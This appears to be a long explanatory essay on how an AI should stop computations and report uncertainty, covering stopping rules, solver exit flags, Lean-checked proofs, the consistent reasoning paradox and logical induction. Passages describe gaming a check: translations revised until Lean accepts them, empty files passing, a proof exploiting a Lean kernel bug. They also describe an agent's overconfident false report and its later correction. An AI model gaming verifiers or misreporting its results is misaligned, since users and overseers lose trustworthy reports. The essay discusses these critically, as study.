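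*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) measured how often stability misleads, on a problem where the learner's error rate can be calculated exactly. Each input is a string of 8, 12 or 16 bits. A hidden rule picks some of the positions, and the right answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits in those positions are 1s, and 0 otherwise. The learner gets right answers from a teacher and has to decide when it can do without the teacher. The target is an error rate of at most 2%.

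Most inputs come from a frequent group that contains a quarter of all strings. The rest come from the full set of strings, and their share is 100%, 10% or 1%, depending on the condition. Lu ran 600 trials per condition, 200 for each string length, and compared six stopping rules. Four of them are the most instructive:

- *Stability* compares the learner's predictions on 128 unlabelled inputs at regular intervals and stops after two comparisons without a change.
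- *Fresh tests* checks the learner on 252 new inputs and stops if it makes no mistakes. It can try this up to eight times.
- *Waiting for enough information* stops when the inputs that happen to have arrived determine the hidden rule completely.
- *Asking for enough information* uses a list, supplied in advance, of inputs that determine the hidden rule, and asks the teacher about those.

If a rule has not stopped by a fixed limit, the learner keeps its teacher. The results for the 10% and 1% conditions were:

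| Stopping rule | Teacher removed (10%) | Removed with error above 2% (10%) | Average number of teacher's answers (10%) | Teacher removed (1%) | Removed with error above 2% (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 99.8% | 32.2% | 27 | 100% | 0.7% |
| Fresh tests | 88.0% | 0% | 1,033 | 90.7% | 0% |
| Waiting for enough information | 76.0% | 0% | 29 | 4.8% | 0% |
| Asking for enough information | 100% | 0% | 12 | 100% | 0% |

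In the 10% condition, the stability rule removed the teacher while the error rate was still too high in 193 of 600 trials (32%). Stopping after a fixed two answers per bit did so in 34% of trials, so checking for stability gave almost no benefit.

This happened because the predictions often had no opportunity to change. With 12-bit strings, the two comparisons cover 12 new answers. Each has a 7.5% chance of being about a string outside the frequent group, so about 39% of the time all 12 are about strings in the group. A learner that already has the right answers for that group then looks stable whether or not it has found the hidden rule. The swan conjecture was stable for the same reason, since it could not have switched during the last 15 swans. When all the inputs came from the full set, the stability check failed in only 0.7% of trials.

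### Low average error and correctness on every input

A learner that is wrong more than 2% of the time has at most a 0.98²⁵², or about 0.6%, chance of passing 252 independent tests without a mistake. With up to eight attempts, each using fresh tests, the chance of wrongly removing the teacher is at most 5%. This guarantee covers only the average error on inputs from the same source as the tests, so the learner may still fail on particular inputs or if the source later changes.

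The 1% condition shows that a learner can meet the error target with the wrong rule. A learner that is right about the frequent group but has the wrong rule errs on half of the inputs that come from the full set, so its overall error rate is 0.5%. (In the 10% condition, the same mistake gives 5%, which misses the target.) The learners that passed the fresh tests had an average error rate of 0.335%. None had an error rate above 2%, and the only possible rates below that are 0 and 0.5%, so about two thirds of them had the wrong rule despite meeting the target.

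An AI in this position can report that its answers are very probably right at least 98% of the time on inputs like the ones it was tested on, but not that it has found the rule. A guarantee of average accuracy is enough for sorting photos, but not if a rare input could do serious damage or an attacker can choose the input.

Asking for enough information took only 12 answers on average and guaranteed correctness on every input, because the learner knew the form of the rule and which inputs would determine it. The comparison is a little unfair to the statistical approach, as Lu acknowledges, because the fresh-test rule didn't use this knowledge or learn from its test answers. The experiments also used artificial problems and a teacher that never made mistakes. A single wrong answer could lead the learner to certify the wrong rule.

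### Three tests that leave two rules

Lu gives a small example of why the number of passed tests can mislead. Write each number in binary and look only at its last three digits. As before, the hidden rule picks some of these digits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of them are 1s. The learner asks about 3, 5 and 6, and the teacher answers 0, 1 and 1. Two rules fit:

| Number | In binary | Rule A: is exactly one of the last two digits a 1? | Rule B: is the third digit from the right a 1? |
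|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 011 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 001 | 1 | 0 |

The learner gained no information from the third test. The number 6 has a 1 exactly where 3 and 5 differ, so under every rule of this form, the answers for 3 and 5 determine the answer for 6. Testing 0 would also be useless, because every rule gives 0 there. The learner would then have tested half of the eight possible patterns without ruling out either A or B. If it tests 1 instead of 6, only one rule is left, so the three answers determine the answer for every number.

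A test is informative only if some remaining hypothesis predicts a different result. An AI that reports "it passed 400 tests" should also say which alternatives those tests could have ruled out.

All this assumes that the hidden rule has the stated form, and Lu proves that no program can derive such a specification from arbitrary code. Suppose one candidate always answers 0, and another answers 1 on input n if a certain program halts within n steps and 0 otherwise. If a list of inputs were guaranteed to separate the candidates whenever they differ, it would include an input on which the second answers 1, if any exists. Checking the list would then reveal whether the program ever halts. But if someone has proved that the candidates differ, a search will find an input that separates them. So the specification has to come from a proof or from the person who set the task, and the AI should report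 which.

### A solver that reports success

Many numerical programs return a flag with the answer to indicate whether the calculation succeeded. The flag is not a guarantee, but an AI that calls such a program may be inclined to report it as one.

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Extended Smale's 9th Problem*, tested this with linprog, a command in the commercial software MATLAB. It solves linear programs, which ask for the cheapest point that satisfies a set of linear constraints. The problem was tiny:

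minimise x₁ + x₂ subject to x₁ + (1 − δ)x₂ = 1, with x₁ and x₂ at least 0.

Here δ is a small positive number. The solution is (1, 0), with an objective value of 1. The other extreme point is (0, 1/(1 − δ)), and its objective value is slightly higher. All three of the command's algorithms came close to the solution for δ down to 2⁻²⁴. At δ = 2⁻²⁶ (about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸), two of them returned a point 1.4 away from the solution, and the third was off by 0.12. The flag was 1, meaning "converged to a solution", every time.

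The distance between the two extreme points is also about 1.4, so the two algorithms presumably returned the wrong point. The cost at that point is within 2 × 10⁻⁸ of the minimum, so a user would have had an excellent estimate of the lowest cost but a completely wrong plan for achieving it.

MATLAB's lasso command, which fits a statistical model with few variables, has a warning for untrustworthy output. With default settings, its answers were badly wrong for every δ tested from 2⁻⁷ down, and it never issued the warning. Stricter settings produced warnings for some values of δ, but at 2⁻²⁸ the command still returned a wrong answer in under a hundredth of a second with no warning. Allowing far more iterations gave the right answer at 2⁻¹⁵ after 23 minutes, but no output at 2⁻²⁰ after 12 hours. Later versions of MATLAB may do better on these particular problems.

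### Why checking a solver can be harder than solving

Here, a solver's *exit flag* is 1 if its answer is correct to K digits and 0 if it isn't. Bastounis and colleagues prove that for linear programming and several related problems, there are classes of inputs on which no algorithm can compute the exit flag. No randomised algorithm can get it right with probability above one half on every input. More surprisingly, the flag remains uncomputable even if the algorithm is given a solution accurate to more than K digits to compare with. The theorem assumes that algorithms read the input as approximations, to any accuracy they require.

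In the problem above, knowing a correct solution may not help to check another one. Suppose δ may also be exactly 0. In that case, every point from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is a solution, with objective value 1. If δ is positive, however small, only (1, 0) is a solution. Now suppose a solver has returned (0, 1), and somebody supplies (1, 0). Since (1, 0) is correct in both cases, it doesn't show whether (0, 1) is also correct. That depends on whether δ is exactly 0. An approximation of δ can show that it is positive, but no finite number of approximations can show that it is 0. The claim that the solver succeeded can therefore be refuted if it is false but never confirmed if it is true, even though the problem is trivial to solve.

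The theorem shows that, for the classes of inputs it covers, deciding whether the solver succeeded is strictly harder than solving the problem, in the following sense. No algorithm can solve the problem to K digits on these inputs, but one could if it were given a source of correct exit flags. A source of correct solutions would still not let any algorithm compute the exit flags.

Flags can still be useful. Bastounis and colleagues also describe a class of inputs on which a correct solution makes the exit flag computable, and if all the numbers in a linear program are exact fractions, an algorithm can solve it exactly. But the theorem rules out a flag that is right on every input in certain classes, so an AI that has only the flag should report "linprog returned this point and reported convergence" and look for a separate check before calling the point a solution.

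### A known rate of convergence

An AI can work out when to stop if it has a computable bound on the rate of convergence, as it does for the square root of 2. Such a bound is a better reason to stop than stability because it applies to the distance between an output and the limit, while stability concerns only the distance between successive outputs.

These distances can be very different. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, in which the nth term is 1/n², reaches 1.643935 after 1,000 terms, and each further term is smaller than a millionth. But there are so many further terms that together they add about a thousandth, and the limit is 1.644934. An AI that stopped after 1,000 terms and reported six decimal places would be wrong in the third.

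A proved bound can show how far a partial sum of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … is from its limit. For n above 1, the term 1/n² is between 1/n − 1/(n + 1) and 1/(n − 1) − 1/n. When we add these differences over all the terms after the first 1,000, nearly everything cancels, so the missing part must be between 1/1001 and 1/1000. The AI can therefore report as final that the limit is between 1.644933 and 1.644935. The terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … also become as small as we like, but their sum grows without limit, so no such bound exists.

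The rate of convergence has to come from a proof about the calculation. If an AI plots its last fifty outputs, sees the changes halve each time and extrapolates, it is still relying on observed stability, though in a more elaborate form.

Whether a guarantee is available can also depend on the accuracy the user wants. For instance, Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always produce six correct digits for a certain class of linear programs. Some algorithm can always produce five, but no time limit is long enough for every input. Producing four takes time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. If an AI can't guarantee the accuracy a user asked for, it should find out whether it can guarantee slightly less.

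### How a certificate settles a single case

A certificate makes the history of the calculation irrelevant. In the small linear program, δ and x₂ are never negative, so

x₁ + x₂ ≥ x₁ + (1 − δ)x₂ = 1.

The objective is at least 1 at every permitted point and exactly 1 at (1, 0). This proves that (1, 0) is a solution, whatever flag the solver returned and however small δ is.

A proof can also make an answer final when a procedure reaches it only in the limit. Suppose a program starts at 1, keeps adding 2 and stops if it reaches exactly 100. Running it will never settle whether it stops. But the number is odd at the start, adding 2 keeps it odd, and 100 is even. These facts are quick to check and cover all of the infinitely many steps, so the AI can report "it never stops" as final.

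The computer-assisted proof of Kepler's conjecture had to settle more than 50,000 questions of the form "does some point satisfy these constraints with an objective value, to six decimal places, of at most M?", with inputs that were themselves approximations. Bastounis and colleagues prove that even a true "yes" to such a question can be impossible to confirm, so the computation could have run forever although every answer was "yes". It finished because in each case some point had an objective value strictly less than M, and a sufficiently accurate approximation can confirm a strict inequality.

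### What a proof checked in Lean certifies

The strongest certificates are formal proofs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes these as proofs checked exhaustively, usually by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. An AI that relies on a formal proof still needs the checker to be correct and the formal statement to match what the user asked.

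Proof checkers sometimes fail. The Collatz conjecture states that if you repeatedly halve a number when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1 from every starting number. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) reports that Lean and a second, independent checker both accepted a proof that the conjecture is false. The proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs. Lean has since gained several more kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one of them comes with a proof that its checking method is consistent, assuming that set theory is. Breitner, who created that kernel, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless someone explicitly asked it to.

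The larger problem is whether the formal statement matches the question. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis and colleagues, October 2026) argues that a translation is not necessarily faithful just because Lean accepts it. If a user asks for a proof that there are infinitely many odd numbers, and the AI mistakenly formalises "there are infinitely many primes", Lean will still accept a correct proof of the statement about primes.

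Their default-value example, the textbook passage about r = 1/(n + 1), is harder to spot. No suitable n exists for the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, so Lean gives n the default value 0. Then r is 1, the identity (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1 holds, and Lean accepts the file.

Now suppose an AI follows the obvious procedure of revising its translation until Lean accepts it. Acceptance is then the stopping rule, and it fires on a translation that has replaced an undefined number with 1. The certificate is genuine, but it belongs to a different claim. One remedy is to state separately in Lean that a suitable n exists. For this polynomial, that statement is false, so no revised proof could get it accepted. The AI could then report:

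> Lean accepts the identity, but I can't confirm the passage in your book. The passage assumes that a suitable n exists, but none does for this polynomial, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is a solution for every n.

A Lean proof may not answer the user's question, even when the Lean statement matches the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a wrong proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)². They asked for that argument in Lean. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof. This shows that the theorem is true, but it doesn't tell a user who wanted the written proof checked that the proof was wrong.

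The same distinction applies to OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. In one lemma, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the Lean version needs five. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and don't claim that the paper is wrong, but they point out that the code doesn't verify the paper's argument.

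### Checking that the statement matches the question

Mismatches are common enough that an AI should look for them every time. In the first run of a system described in *Beyond Correctness* (2026), all five files that passed were empty, because an empty file compiles without errors. After the developers excluded empty files, the system produced a correct definition with no theorem. A pilot study in *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) found that 19% of one system's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning.

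One example in *The Faithfulness Gap* is the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A translation is false if it omits the condition that the set is non-empty, because a function on the empty set has no maximum. If an AI made this mistake and disproved its translation, it would not have disproved the original theorem.

Giving a model Lean's error messages helps it write files that compile, but *Beyond Compilation* (2026) finds that nearly half of that gain comes from files whose statements don't mean the right thing. A statement can also be accurate but too weak. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, some of them with Lean code. According to a passage from it quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main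 theorem. For a paper on Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, the code proves an intermediate corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but readers can easily take "this paper comes with Lean code" to mean "Lean has checked the main result".

No AI can resolve every ambiguity of the textbook kind, but it can compare a particular statement with a particular question. *AIProver* (2026) has its model go through the original theorem clause by clause and find the part of the Lean statement that expresses each object, assumption, quantifier and conclusion. The model then checks the other direction, looking for anything in the Lean statement that the original doesn't contain, such as an added assumption. This second check is easy to skip, but an extra assumption can make a hard theorem trivial. A model can still misjudge its own translation, so for an important result the AI should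 show the user the formal statement and explain it in ordinary words.

The recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis went through all of these checks. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four. The formal statement came from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, where experts had already vetted it, and not from the AI that wrote the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved in the code is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

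*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that the proof was released only as Lean code. So there was no written argument that the code might have failed to match. If a user asks why the hypothesis is true, the certificate alone doesn't provide an explanation a person could follow.

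## Choosing between the current answer, a probability and "I don't know"

An AI with neither a certificate nor an error bound still has to reply. Suppose a user's script has been running for six hours and the user asks whether it will ever finish. The AI has read the code and found no proof either way. It could say "I don't know", give a probability, or answer "no" and retract it if the script finishes. Each of these policies works for some purposes and fails for others.

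### Asserting only what is certified

An AI that asserts only what it can certify is never wrong, but it may often have to say "I don't know". The *Consistent Reasoning Paradox* (Bastounis et al., 2024) shows that this is sometimes unavoidable, even for problems that look like school arithmetic.

*Consistent reasoning* here means answering a problem correctly however it is worded. In the main example, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments that deliver a₁ and a₂ per second, in the shortest total time. The best plan uses only the faster treatment, so if a₁ is 1/10 and a₂ is 1/2, the answer is two seconds of the second treatment and none of the first. If the rates are equal, any split of the time is equally good.

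The wording can also describe a rate by a program that, given any n, outputs a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of it. Many different programs describe the same rate. For simplicity, suppose that the only possible tie is at a rate of 1/2. The paradox then has five parts:

1. If each problem comes in only one wording, some AI solves them all without error. It can store the one description of the tie, and otherwise compare closer and closer approximations until one rate is clearly higher. If it receives a different description of the tie, it runs forever, but it never gives a wrong answer.
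2. If an AI accepts every wording and always answers, it is wrong infinitely often, however much time and memory it has.
3. Detecting these errors is harder than solving the problems. The limits on exit flags apply here too, even to checkers that use random numbers.
4. An AI can give a correct answer that no AI can prove from ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics.
5. A trustworthy AI exists if it may say "I don't know". It receives a problem in any wording and a time limit, and within that time it either gives a correct answer with a proof or gives up. With enough time, it solves every problem except the tie.

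A simplified argument shows why an AI that always answers must fail. Suppose two programs compute the rates, and each runs the AI on the problem that the programs describe, which is possible because a program can refer to its own code by a standard construction. Both output 1/2 until the AI replies. If the AI replies after 1,000 steps with a plan that relies mostly on the first treatment, the program for a₁ switches to 1/2 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is close enough to 1/2 that all its earlier approximations are still valid. The second treatment is now faster, so the AI's plan is wrong.

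A similar construction gives a correct answer without a proof. The two programs now search through all proofs from ZFC. If they find a proof that some plan is best for these rates, they lower the rate of the treatment that the plan relies on most, which makes the plan wrong. If ZFC proves only true statements, they never find such a proof. The rates therefore stay equal, so every split of the time is correct, but ZFC can't prove that any of them is.

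Failure to recognise paraphrases doesn't fully explain the difficulty. In an example from Bastounis and colleagues, the number of polar bears in the Sahara equals zero times a₁. The answer is 0 whichever program describes a₁, so the AI can reason consistently without knowing which descriptions are equivalent. They prove that solving the problems in the paradox is strictly easier than either recognising equivalent descriptions or solving the halting problem.

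### The "I don't know" function and the time limit

Every trustworthy AI of this type has an *"I don't know" function*, which is 1 for inputs that the AI answers given enough time and 0 for inputs on which it always gives up. For the two treatments, the function is 1 exactly when the rates differ.

This function is in Σ1. As with δ in the small linear program, close enough approximations can prove that the rates differ, but no approximation can prove that they are equal.

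The AI needs a time limit because it cannot always work out for itself when to give up. Suppose an AI with no time limit always replied, saying "I don't know" for ties and giving a plan otherwise. The two programs could again run it on their own description. If it gave a plan, they would leave the rates equal, so it should have said "I don't know". If it said "I don't know", they would lower one rate, so it should have given a plan.

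More generally, Bastounis and colleagues prove that a trustworthy AI with an adjustable time limit and a given "I don't know" function exists if and only if the function is in Σ1 and some algorithm solves the problem wherever the function is 1. If the AI has no adjustable time limit, the function has to be computable.

An AI can use a fixed time limit, such as ten minutes for every question. Its "I don't know" function is then computable, but it will give up on some questions that it could have solved in eleven minutes. An honest "I don't know" should therefore state the limit, as in "I found no answer in ten minutes." Claiming that nobody can answer the question would require a proof.

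### A truth that an AI can't assert

In the treatment example, the AI gives up only where it can't find a proof. A system that never errs must also withhold some statements that people can easily prove, as Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, show. They call a system *accurate* if it is right whenever it doesn't abstain, and *trusted* if people assume that it is accurate. Their proof uses a program that asks the system about itself. In the simplest version, the system always replies, and the program has three steps:

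1. Ask the system whether this program always stops.
2. If the reply is "it always stops", loop forever.
3. After any other reply, stop.

If the system replied "it always stops", the reply would be false, so an accurate system never gives that reply. The program therefore always stops. Anyone who assumes the system is accurate can prove this in a few lines, but the system itself has to abstain.

The full proof doesn't assume that the system always replies. It uses a checking program that receives another program P and a supposed record of the system's run on P. The checking program goes through the record line by line, which always takes finite time. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that P always stops, the checking program runs P on the same input and returns something different from P's output. If the system is accurate, P stops in that case, so the checking program always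 stops. But if the system ever gave that verdict about the checking program itself, the checking program's output on that record would have to differ from itself.

Developers could train a new version of the system to recognise this program, but the same construction would give another program that defeats it. The problem also arises for questions that a finite calculation could settle. For any number T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that doesn't stop within T steps, with a short proof of this for anyone who trusts the system. The program stops only if the system replies that the program won't stop within T steps. If the system gave that reply early, the program would stop in time and make the reply false. So the system has to run for almost T steps or say "I don't know".

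Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that an accurate, trusted system can't reason at a human level, but their definition of "human level" is strict. The system must be able to solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. The people in the proof also have an advantage, because the program doesn't react to what they say. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that human reasoning is better in general.

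Outside a formal setting that allows only a verdict or an abstention, an AI could report "if I never make a false claim, this program always stops". The program reacts only to the unconditional verdict, so the conditional statement is true. A user who trusts the AI never to make a false claim can then conclude that the program always stops.

Self-reference can also arise without anyone trying to trap the AI. Suppose a scheduler cancels any job as soon as the AI reports that the job will never stop. The job then stops, so the report is false as worded. The AI can avoid this by reporting that the job won't finish on its own.

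### Reporting a conjecture and standing ready to retract it

An AI that insists on certainty can never tell the user that a script runs forever unless it finds a proof. Like a sceptic who refuses to generalise from the ravens he has seen, it will never accept some true generalisations. If it instead reports its current answer as a conjecture, it will eventually be right about every limit-computable question for which it has a suitable procedure.

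An AI can keep a promise to report any change only while the procedure keeps running and the AI can still reach the user. If it stops the script to save money, it won't find out whether the script would have finished. If the conversation ends, it can't send a correction. The AI should therefore include an end date in the promise, such as "I'll keep checking until Friday".

A retraction may also come too late. If the user deletes a script's input files because the AI said the script would never finish, a later correction won't restore them. The user can reasonably act on a conjecture when the step is reversible, such as starting a second attempt on another machine. Before the user takes an irreversible step, the AI should repeat that it has no proof.

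A conjecture and a proved answer can sound the same, so if an AI reports both, the user needs a label to tell which answers could change. The AI may later withdraw any of its conjectures. An AI with a time limit that gives only proved answers may go from "I don't know" to an answer, but never back.

A conjecture doesn't convey how likely it is to be right. The AI's current answer was "no" after one second and is still "no" after six hours, even if the probability that it is right has changed.

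### Stating a probability

Suppose the script costs $2 an hour to run and its result is worth $300 to the user. Another day of running would cost up to $48, which is worth paying if the chance of finishing within that day is above 16%. The user can't judge whether the chance is that high from "I don't know" or "no". But if 12 of 400 earlier jobs that had run for six hours finished within the next day, the AI can give a chance of about 3%, and the user has a good reason to stop the script.

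The probability that the script will finish within the next day is more useful for the decision than the probability that it will ever finish. It is also easier to test, because a day later everyone can see whether a script left running has finished.

It is less clear what a probability should mean for purely mathematical questions. Ordinary probability theory gives every logical consequence of the known facts a probability of 1. So once the code is known, "this program stops at step one trillion" has a probability of 0 or 1, even if nobody has done the calculation. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed *logical induction*, which assigns probabilities to such statements and revises them while the calculation runs.

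Logical induction works like a betting market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. Every day, one process adds to a list of theorems proved from the axioms, and a separate algorithm sets the price of each share. A price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30%. The traders are programs whose bets are quick to compute. The algorithm must set prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

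This requirement forces every price to converge. Suppose the price of one share kept moving from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back. A trader who repeatedly bought one share below 40 cents and sold it above 60 would gain at least 20 cents each time and never have more than 40 cents at risk. The trader's profits would grow without limit, which the requirement forbids.

Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that satisfies the requirement. It lists the traders one after another, limits how much each can lose, and chooses prices at which their combined bets can gain almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true. The price of a statement tends to 1 if the axioms prove it and to 0 if they refute it. If the axioms do neither, the price tends to a number strictly between 0 and 1. The prices can also be sensible long before a proof is available. For example, the prices of statements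 such as "this digit is a 7" about very distant digits of π tend towards 10%, provided no quick betting method can find a pattern in those digits.

But these probabilities converge without a computable error bound, just like the answers they are meant to replace. Suppose the axioms prove only true statements, and take the statement "program P halts". If P halts, the axioms prove it, and the price tends to 1. If P never halts, they can't prove that it does, so the price tends to something below 1. If we could compute a bound on the distance between each price and its limit, we could eventually confirm in this second case that the limit is below 1, which would show that P never halts. By running P at the same time, we could decide the halting problem, which is impossible.

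When a logical inductor assigns a statement a probability of 97%, that probability may still be far from its final value. If a program P never halts but the axioms can't prove it, the probability of "P never halts" won't reach 100% even in the limit. The published algorithm is much too slow for practical use. A language model that outputs "97%" isn't running this algorithm, so the algorithm's guarantees don't apply to it.

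### Whether an AI can be "almost sure"

Bastounis and colleagues summarize their theorem too broadly when they write that an advanced AI "cannot be 'almost sure'" and that it either knows with certainty that it is correct or has no better chance than a coin flip. The theorem does not show this for every question, so it does not rule out an AI honestly reporting a probability of 97% for some questions.

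Suppose a checker uses random coin flips to decide whether another AI's answer is correct, and its probability of being right, taken over those flips, is above 1/2 for every input in some collection. Then a checker without randomness can be right on all of those inputs. It goes through the possible sequences of flips, adds up the probabilities of those that lead to each verdict, and gives the first verdict whose total is above 1/2, which must be correct. For the problems in the paradox, no checker without randomness is right on every input, so every randomised checker has at least one input on which its probability of being right is 1/2 or less.

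The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every input, but it doesn't mean an AI has to guess whenever it lacks a proof. Suppose a deterministic checker gives the right verdict on 9,990 of the 10,000 questions in a company's archive. On each of the other ten, its chance of being right is zero, which the theorem allows. But if someone picks a question from the archive at random, the verdict has a 99.9% chance of being right. *Calibration* means that stated probabilities match how often the statements turn out true, normally across a population of questions such as this archive.

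The claim about complete certainty needs a similar qualification. Removing the randomness gives a checker that is right on every input in the collection, but a user can rely on this only after showing that their question belongs to the collection, and the theorem provides no general way to show that.

Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a limit on calibration, again requiring it for every input. Their programs may use random numbers. If a system answers "halts" with probability p, the program's true chance of halting must be within 0.25 of p. They show that for any such system that always finishes running, there is a program that provably halts with a probability of at least 99% but on which the system always abstains. Under this definition, a system may not answer "halts" half the time for a program without randomness, since such a program either halts or doesn't. The usual definition allows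 a system to give each program in a group a 50% probability of halting if half of them halt.

One of Bastounis and colleagues' two main reasons for taking the worst cases seriously is that anybody with the AI's code can write them down. For an AI that always answers, they show how to construct a trillion questions about basic arithmetic that it will fail, each at most 3,312 characters longer than the AI's program if the language is MATLAB. The construction needs only the part of the program that handles arithmetic, so the questions can be much shorter than the whole AI.

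Their other reason is that an AI on a par with humans couldn't refuse long questions. A person can find the last digit of 000…01 by scrolling to the end, however many zeros there are, but an AI with a fixed maximum input length would fail on a long enough version.

These reasons are strong if an attacker has the code or if a single error would be a disaster. They matter less in everyday use. A deployed language model accepts far less text than its parameters take up, and it has no separate arithmetic code that someone could copy into a question. Panigrahy and Sharan also concede that a system with these limits could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, although they think that questions that require a system to reason about itself may become more plausible as systems become more general.

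*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) doesn't apply the paradox directly to current language models, because they don't reason consistently in the formal sense. It also distinguishes four things that people call abstention: the formal "I don't know" function, declining to answer when confidence falls below a threshold, refusing because of a policy, and giving a partial answer. A model that declines below 90% confidence may be useful, but it is still sometimes wrong, so it doesn't meet the formal standard of never erring.

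### What OpenAI's guidelines recommend

Developers also have to decide how their models should choose between these policies. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls it a formal framework for model behaviour, so it shows what OpenAI intends rather than what the models do.

In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A model should express uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does. By default, the model should use ordinary phrases such as "I think" and give percentages only if the user or developer asks for them.

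In the examples, OpenAI objects to both overconfidence and empty caution. If a model can't solve a hard competition problem, it may say so and offer to try other approaches, which OpenAI treats as a minor issue. A confident wrong solution is a violation, and so is the reply "This question is too hard for me". In another example, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. The model should give the reported reasons and add that neither company has confirmed them. Replying only that the reason is hard to know and everything is speculation is a violation.

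The ranking places a hedged right answer above silence and a hedged wrong one below it, but the AI doesn't know in advance which it will give, so the ranking doesn't determine how likely an answer must be before it is better than no answer. For limit-computable questions, the AI can often avoid this choice by reporting a narrower fact. For example, it can confidently report that a script hasn't finished in six hours, when it might be wrong to say that the script will never finish. The narrower fact doesn't fully answer the question, so the AI should also say what it expects.

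According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI updated the document on August 18, 2026, adding a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and removing outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning models. The wording on uncertainty may therefore have changed since October 2025.

### A general report format

An AI doesn't have to commit itself to one policy for every question. It can keep the word "certified" for what it has proved, give its conjecture as the current answer and add a probability if it has a basis for one. For the script, a complete report would contain the following:

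| Item | Report after six hours |
|---|---|
| Current answer | The script won't finish on its own |
| Status | Provisional |
| Budget spent | Six hours of running, plus 20 minutes of looking for a proof in the code |
| What could overturn it | The script finishes |
| Whether more work could settle it | More running can only confirm that it finishes; a proof could settle either answer, but there may not be one |
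| Probability and its basis | About 3% that it finishes within the next day, because 12 of 400 earlier jobs did |

The status is *certified* if the AI has a proof or other certificate for the answer. It is *bounded* if the AI has certified limits on the answer, such as "the shortest program has at most 812 characters", or on how often the answer can still change. Otherwise it is *provisional*. Different parts of a reply can have different statuses. For example, the statement that the script hasn't finished yet is certified, even though the prediction is provisional.

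A probability can come from a frequency, a model with stated assumptions or the AI's own judgement, and the AI should tell the user which. If it cites "12 of 400 earlier jobs", the user can object that this script is much larger than those jobs. If the AI has only its own judgement, "probably not" is often better than "3%", because an exact figure suggests data that doesn't exist. This also fits OpenAI's default of using words unless someone asks for numbers.

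Six items are too many for most conversations. The AI should put the answer and its status first, and it can leave out anything that wouldn't affect what the user does. OpenAI similarly advises starting with the key points when reporting the side effects of an action, and offering a fuller record on request.

### When the user demands yes or no

Suppose the user writes, "Just tell me yes or no. Will it ever finish?" A reply can be short and still show that the answer is provisional:

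> Probably not. It hasn't finished in six hours, but I have no proof that it never will.

A lecture on the halting problem or a bare "no" would be worse. The lecture would delay the answer without helping the user decide, and the user might treat the "no" as final and delete the input files.

If another program reads the reply and accepts only "yes" or "no", the AI should ask the developer to define the two values so that whichever one it gives is always true. For example, "yes" could mean "the script has finished" and "no" could mean "it hasn't finished so far". If the developer insists on a prediction, the AI can give its current answer and record the uncertainty in a log or a separate field. If a wrong value could trigger something irreversible, such as deleting data, the AI should leave the field empty and ask a person to decide.

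### When an agent has to correct an earlier report

An agent that works for days will sometimes find that one of its own reports was false. Suppose it reported on Monday at 10:00 that an export job was stuck in an endless loop, and the sales team used last month's figures as a result. The job had been running for six hours at that point. On Thursday it finishes. The agent could write:

> This corrects my report of Monday, 10:00, in which I wrongly stated that the export job was stuck in an endless loop. The job finished today at 03:00, after 71 hours. On Monday I knew only that it had run for six hours without finishing, and I should have said so. Because of my report, the sales team used last month's figures in Tuesday's forecast. I have told them that the new figures are ready, but I haven't changed the forecast.

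The correction separates the false claim from the true observation behind it. It also covers what others did because of the claim. If the agent reported only that the job had finished, the sales team might not realise that its forecast relied on the earlier report.

If the agent had reported on Monday that "the job hasn't finished in six hours, so I am treating it as stuck for now", it would only need to send an update, because that report would still be true. The sales team would need the new figures just as much.

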